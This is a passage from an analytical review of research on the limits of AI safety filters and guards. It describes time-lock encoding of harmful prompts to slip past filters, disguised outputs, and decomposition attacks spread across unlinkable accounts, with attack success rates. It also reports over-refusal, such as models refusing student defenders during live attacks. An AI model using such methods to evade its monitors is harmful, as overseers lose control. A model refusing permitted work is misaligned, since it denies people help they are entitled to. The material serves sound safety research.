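Even when a policy is decidable, a guard can also fail because it has too little computing power. Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) for filters that screen a model's prompts or outputs without access to the model's internals. Their argument uses a time-lock puzzle, which Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) compares to a box that nobody can open until a set time has passed.

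Rivest, Shamir and Wagner published the classic puzzle in 1996. The person setting it multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n and picks a starting number r. To open the lock, one must square r over and over, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. The result is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

For example, let n be 77, r be 2 and t be 10. Start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Somebody who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip most of the work. They divide 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 6 × 10, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then compute 2⁴ = 16. When n is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a shortcut that works without the two primes. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The answer can serve as the key to a hidden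 message.

If a filter is much faster than the model it protects, an attacker can encode a harmful request so that the model has time to decode it and the filter does not. Ball and colleagues show how to make the encoded prompt look ordinary. They prove that, for any source of varied harmless prompts, there is a model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Such a filter will therefore pass nearly all of these harmful prompts if it passes nearly all the harmless ones.

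The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers commonly believe but have not proved. Quantum computers would break the 1996 version, though some newer versions may resist them. The theorem also concerns a model that Ball and colleagues designed to look for these puzzles and solve them, which they accept may seem contrived. They reply that a filter imposed from outside ought to work for any model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a good argument against a regulator relying on filters for models it cannot inspect, but a weaker one against a developer who trains both the model and the filter. Ball and colleagues' variants of the theorem for more powerful filters also assume that the model shares a secret with the attacker or publishes a key for attackers to use.

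For output filters, the result holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues define harm by an output's eventual effects in the world, which neither the model nor the filter can work out in time. They then construct a model whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from a safe model's outputs. The proof uses an artificial definition of harm, in which an output is harmful if a lock hidden inside it contains something harmful. Their more realistic example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. Consensus sampling does not need to recognise such outputs, because it compares how probable they are under several models.

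Filters also have trouble with disguised answers that the reader can decode. Glukhov and colleagues assume that a model can apply any reversible code to its output, and that the user might know any such code. Any text could then be a forbidden text in disguise, so a filter that looks only at outputs must either pass everything or block everything. Unlike the decidability theorem, this argument covers outputs of limited length, but it assumes the worst about both the model and the user.

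Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude in the revised version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability, and that filters need access to the model's internals. The theorem supports the second conclusion more directly than the first. It compares how long the filter and the model can work on a prompt, and a monitor inside the model, such as Anthropic's probe, can use work the model has already done. The theorem doesn't rule out that such a probe would detect a hidden request once the model had unlocked it, but nobody has proved that it would.

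Ball and colleagues also apply their results to Bengio's Scientist AI. Bengio says the guard must be as intelligent as the agent it monitors, and they ask why anyone would then use the untrusted agent. One possible answer is that finding a good plan can take much more work than checking one, so a capable guard may still be a poor substitute for the agent. But the theorem on output filters implies that checking can also be hard, and a guard that refuses whatever it cannot check would refuse many good plans.

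### Harmful tasks made of permitted parts

Even a guard that judged every single answer correctly would miss a harmful task that somebody had divided into permitted parts, like the two questions about starting a car. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the harm then lies in the combination of answers, not in any one of them. Honest users ask for the same parts every day, so a guard has no reason to refuse any one part. A statistical proof that fewer than one answer in a million is harmful doesn't help either if the labeller correctly counts every part as harmless.

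The attacker has to know how to divide the task and put the answers together. Glukhov and colleagues note that a model can give out every letter of the alphabet without helping someone who doesn't already know what to spell. The threat is therefore greatest for tasks that are easy to plan but have parts that are hard to make. The researchers say people would need to assess the threat case by case.

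The obvious remedy is to judge a user's requests together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, accept that this works if the provider can tell which requests belong to one attacker. They study what happens when the attacker spreads the requests over accounts that the provider cannot connect. Suppose a task needs three parts, and that 10 honest users ask for part A, 20 for part B and 50 for part C. The guard can stop the task by refusing part A to everyone, at a cost of 10 honest refusals. Refusing it half the time costs five honest refusals on average, and lets the attacker succeed half the time. In general, the lowest success rate that any guard can achieve is

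max(0, 1 − B/D)

where B is the number of honest requests the guard refuses on average, and D is the number it would have to refuse to stop every task for certain. In the example, D is 10. The formula assumes that the attacker tries once for each part and has no other way to get it, and that honest requests come from accounts that look just like the attacker's.

Sun and colleagues then applied this reasoning to 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked directly, along with 11,393 honest requests for the same parts. Even an ideal guard that knew exactly which part each request would supply had to refuse 2.23% of the honest requests to stop a quarter of the tasks, and 17.54% to stop them all. If an attacker can retry after a refusal, their success rate approaches 100% as retries increase, for any fixed low rate at which the guard refuses honest requests. This is because the attacker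 learns which requests get through, while the guard never learns whether a refusal was right.

They also tested ten policies, allowing each to refuse at most 1% of the matching honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time after one attempt and every time after two. The tasks were synthetic, and the attacker could always get a new account that the provider couldn't link to the others. An attacker who had to pay or show identification for each new account would do less well.

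Linking requests can still help against attackers who hide less carefully. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that compares new requests with related ones from other accounts and sends suspicious groups to a judge. It caught cyberattacks earlier than a standard monitor and refused fewer harmless conversations. The paper concludes that this helps to catch distributed misuse but doesn't solve the problem.

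If honest users keep stable accounts, a guard can flag new accounts as suspicious, but then it turns away honest newcomers. Sun and colleagues recommend evidence from outside the conversation, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for creating new identities, or control over how people use the answers. They acknowledge that strong identity checks reduce access and privacy. A provider that relied on them would also have to record what each person asked.

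A different remedy is to limit how much an attacker can learn, whatever they ask. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure a leak by how far the answers raise the attacker's confidence in a forbidden conclusion:

leak = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

If the attacker's confidence rises from 10% to 90%, the leak is 1.98, using natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leak is only 0.02, because the attacker's confidence is still below 1%.

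One way to guarantee a limit on leaks is to answer only some questions, chosen at random. The system gives its real answer with probability t and otherwise returns nothing. To keep the average leak per question at or below ε, t must be at most ε divided by the worst leak that any one question could cause. If the answers are independent, k questions then leak at most k × ε in total. For example, if one answer could leak 2 and the operator accepts a total leak of 0.5 from each user, t can be at most 0.25/k for a user who asks k questions.

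| Questions a user may ask | Leak allowed per question | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 4 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1 in 400 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 1 in 40,000 |

Random refusal denies an honest user the same share of answers as the attacker. It is a crude method, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any method that bounds the leak limits how much an honest user can learn. An honest user can learn a lot only if the knowledge they want differs from what the attacker wants, or if the answers make the attacker more confident of harmless conclusions. A strict limit therefore withholds little from honest users in subjects far from danger and a great deal in dual-use ones. An operator would also need to know how many accounts each person has, so limiting information doesn't remove the need to track users.

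### Safety, trust and ability

A system that may abstain can avoid every error by never answering. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that some loss of ability is unavoidable, using three strict definitions:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
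- It has artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that checks whether programs always stop, and that always gives an output itself. Let G be a program that runs A to check whether G always stops. G runs for ever if A outputs yes, and stops at once if A outputs anything else.

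If A answers yes, the answer is false, so a safe A never answers yes and G always stops. Answering no would also be false, so A has to abstain. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove this way that G stops, although A can never give that answer. Someone who doubts that A is safe has no such proof.

Retraining A to handle G doesn't help, because the new version of A has its own version of G. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to finding paths through networks. The problem arises even in finite networks. For any network size, there is a question whose answer has a short proof, but which a safe, trusted system can answer only after taking almost as many steps as the size of the network. Relaxing the definition of safety does not remove the conflict. If the system always finishes and gives probabilities that must be right to within 0.25, there is a program that provably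 stops at least 99% of the time and on which the system always abstains.

These results depend heavily on the definitions. Safety here means making no false claims, so a system could be safe in this sense and still give accurate instructions for a weapon. The definition of AGI is also very demanding, because a system fails it if it leaves a single problem unsolved. People have similar blind spots. For example, nobody can truthfully say "I will never say this sentence", although a friend could say it about them. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior, and they accept that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of useful problems. They add that general-purpose systems might plausibly meet programs that call those same systems. An agent's guard could face the same situation if the agent writes code that consults the guard.

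For refusal by default, the result means that a system can avoid all false claims by abstaining only if it also abstains on some questions that a person could answer. The result does not show how many such questions come up in practice, and the ones in the proofs are artificial.

### Harm from what a guard withholds

A wrongly blocked answer might have contained a warning or a remedy, but people who argue for a cautious guard usually treat the block as an inconvenience. Amer and colleagues argue that if the stakes are too high to tolerate any unforeseen harm from giving an answer, the same standard should apply to unforeseen harm from withholding one.

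They connect this to the decidability theorem with a conditional argument. Suppose a guard must block every forbidden output and pass every permitted output whose absence could do harm. If nobody knows in advance which permitted outputs those are, the guard must pass every permitted output, which makes it exact. No such guard exists for an undecidable policy and a model that can emit any string. The argument doesn't apply to a weaker guarantee. Several answers may meet the same need, and a guard that passes at least one of them may be good enough.

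Amer and colleagues present these harms as possibilities, not as findings about any particular filter. But when models refused to help student defenders during live attacks on their systems, the refusals plainly reduced safety as well as convenience. The argument is weaker for irreversible actions, because a blocked deletion can usually wait for a person to approve it, though a blocked response to an intrusion may not be able to wait.

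Withholding information can also hide a policy's own mistakes. If a filter suppresses arguments that would expose its flaws, the lack of complaints in what it lets through is poor evidence that it works well. Users can agree to filtering without being able to see what they have lost. Amer and colleagues therefore want people to be able to challenge both accepted and refused outputs, and someone to have the information, time and authority to change the policy. Reviewers could examine the refused outputs without publishing the dangerous ones.
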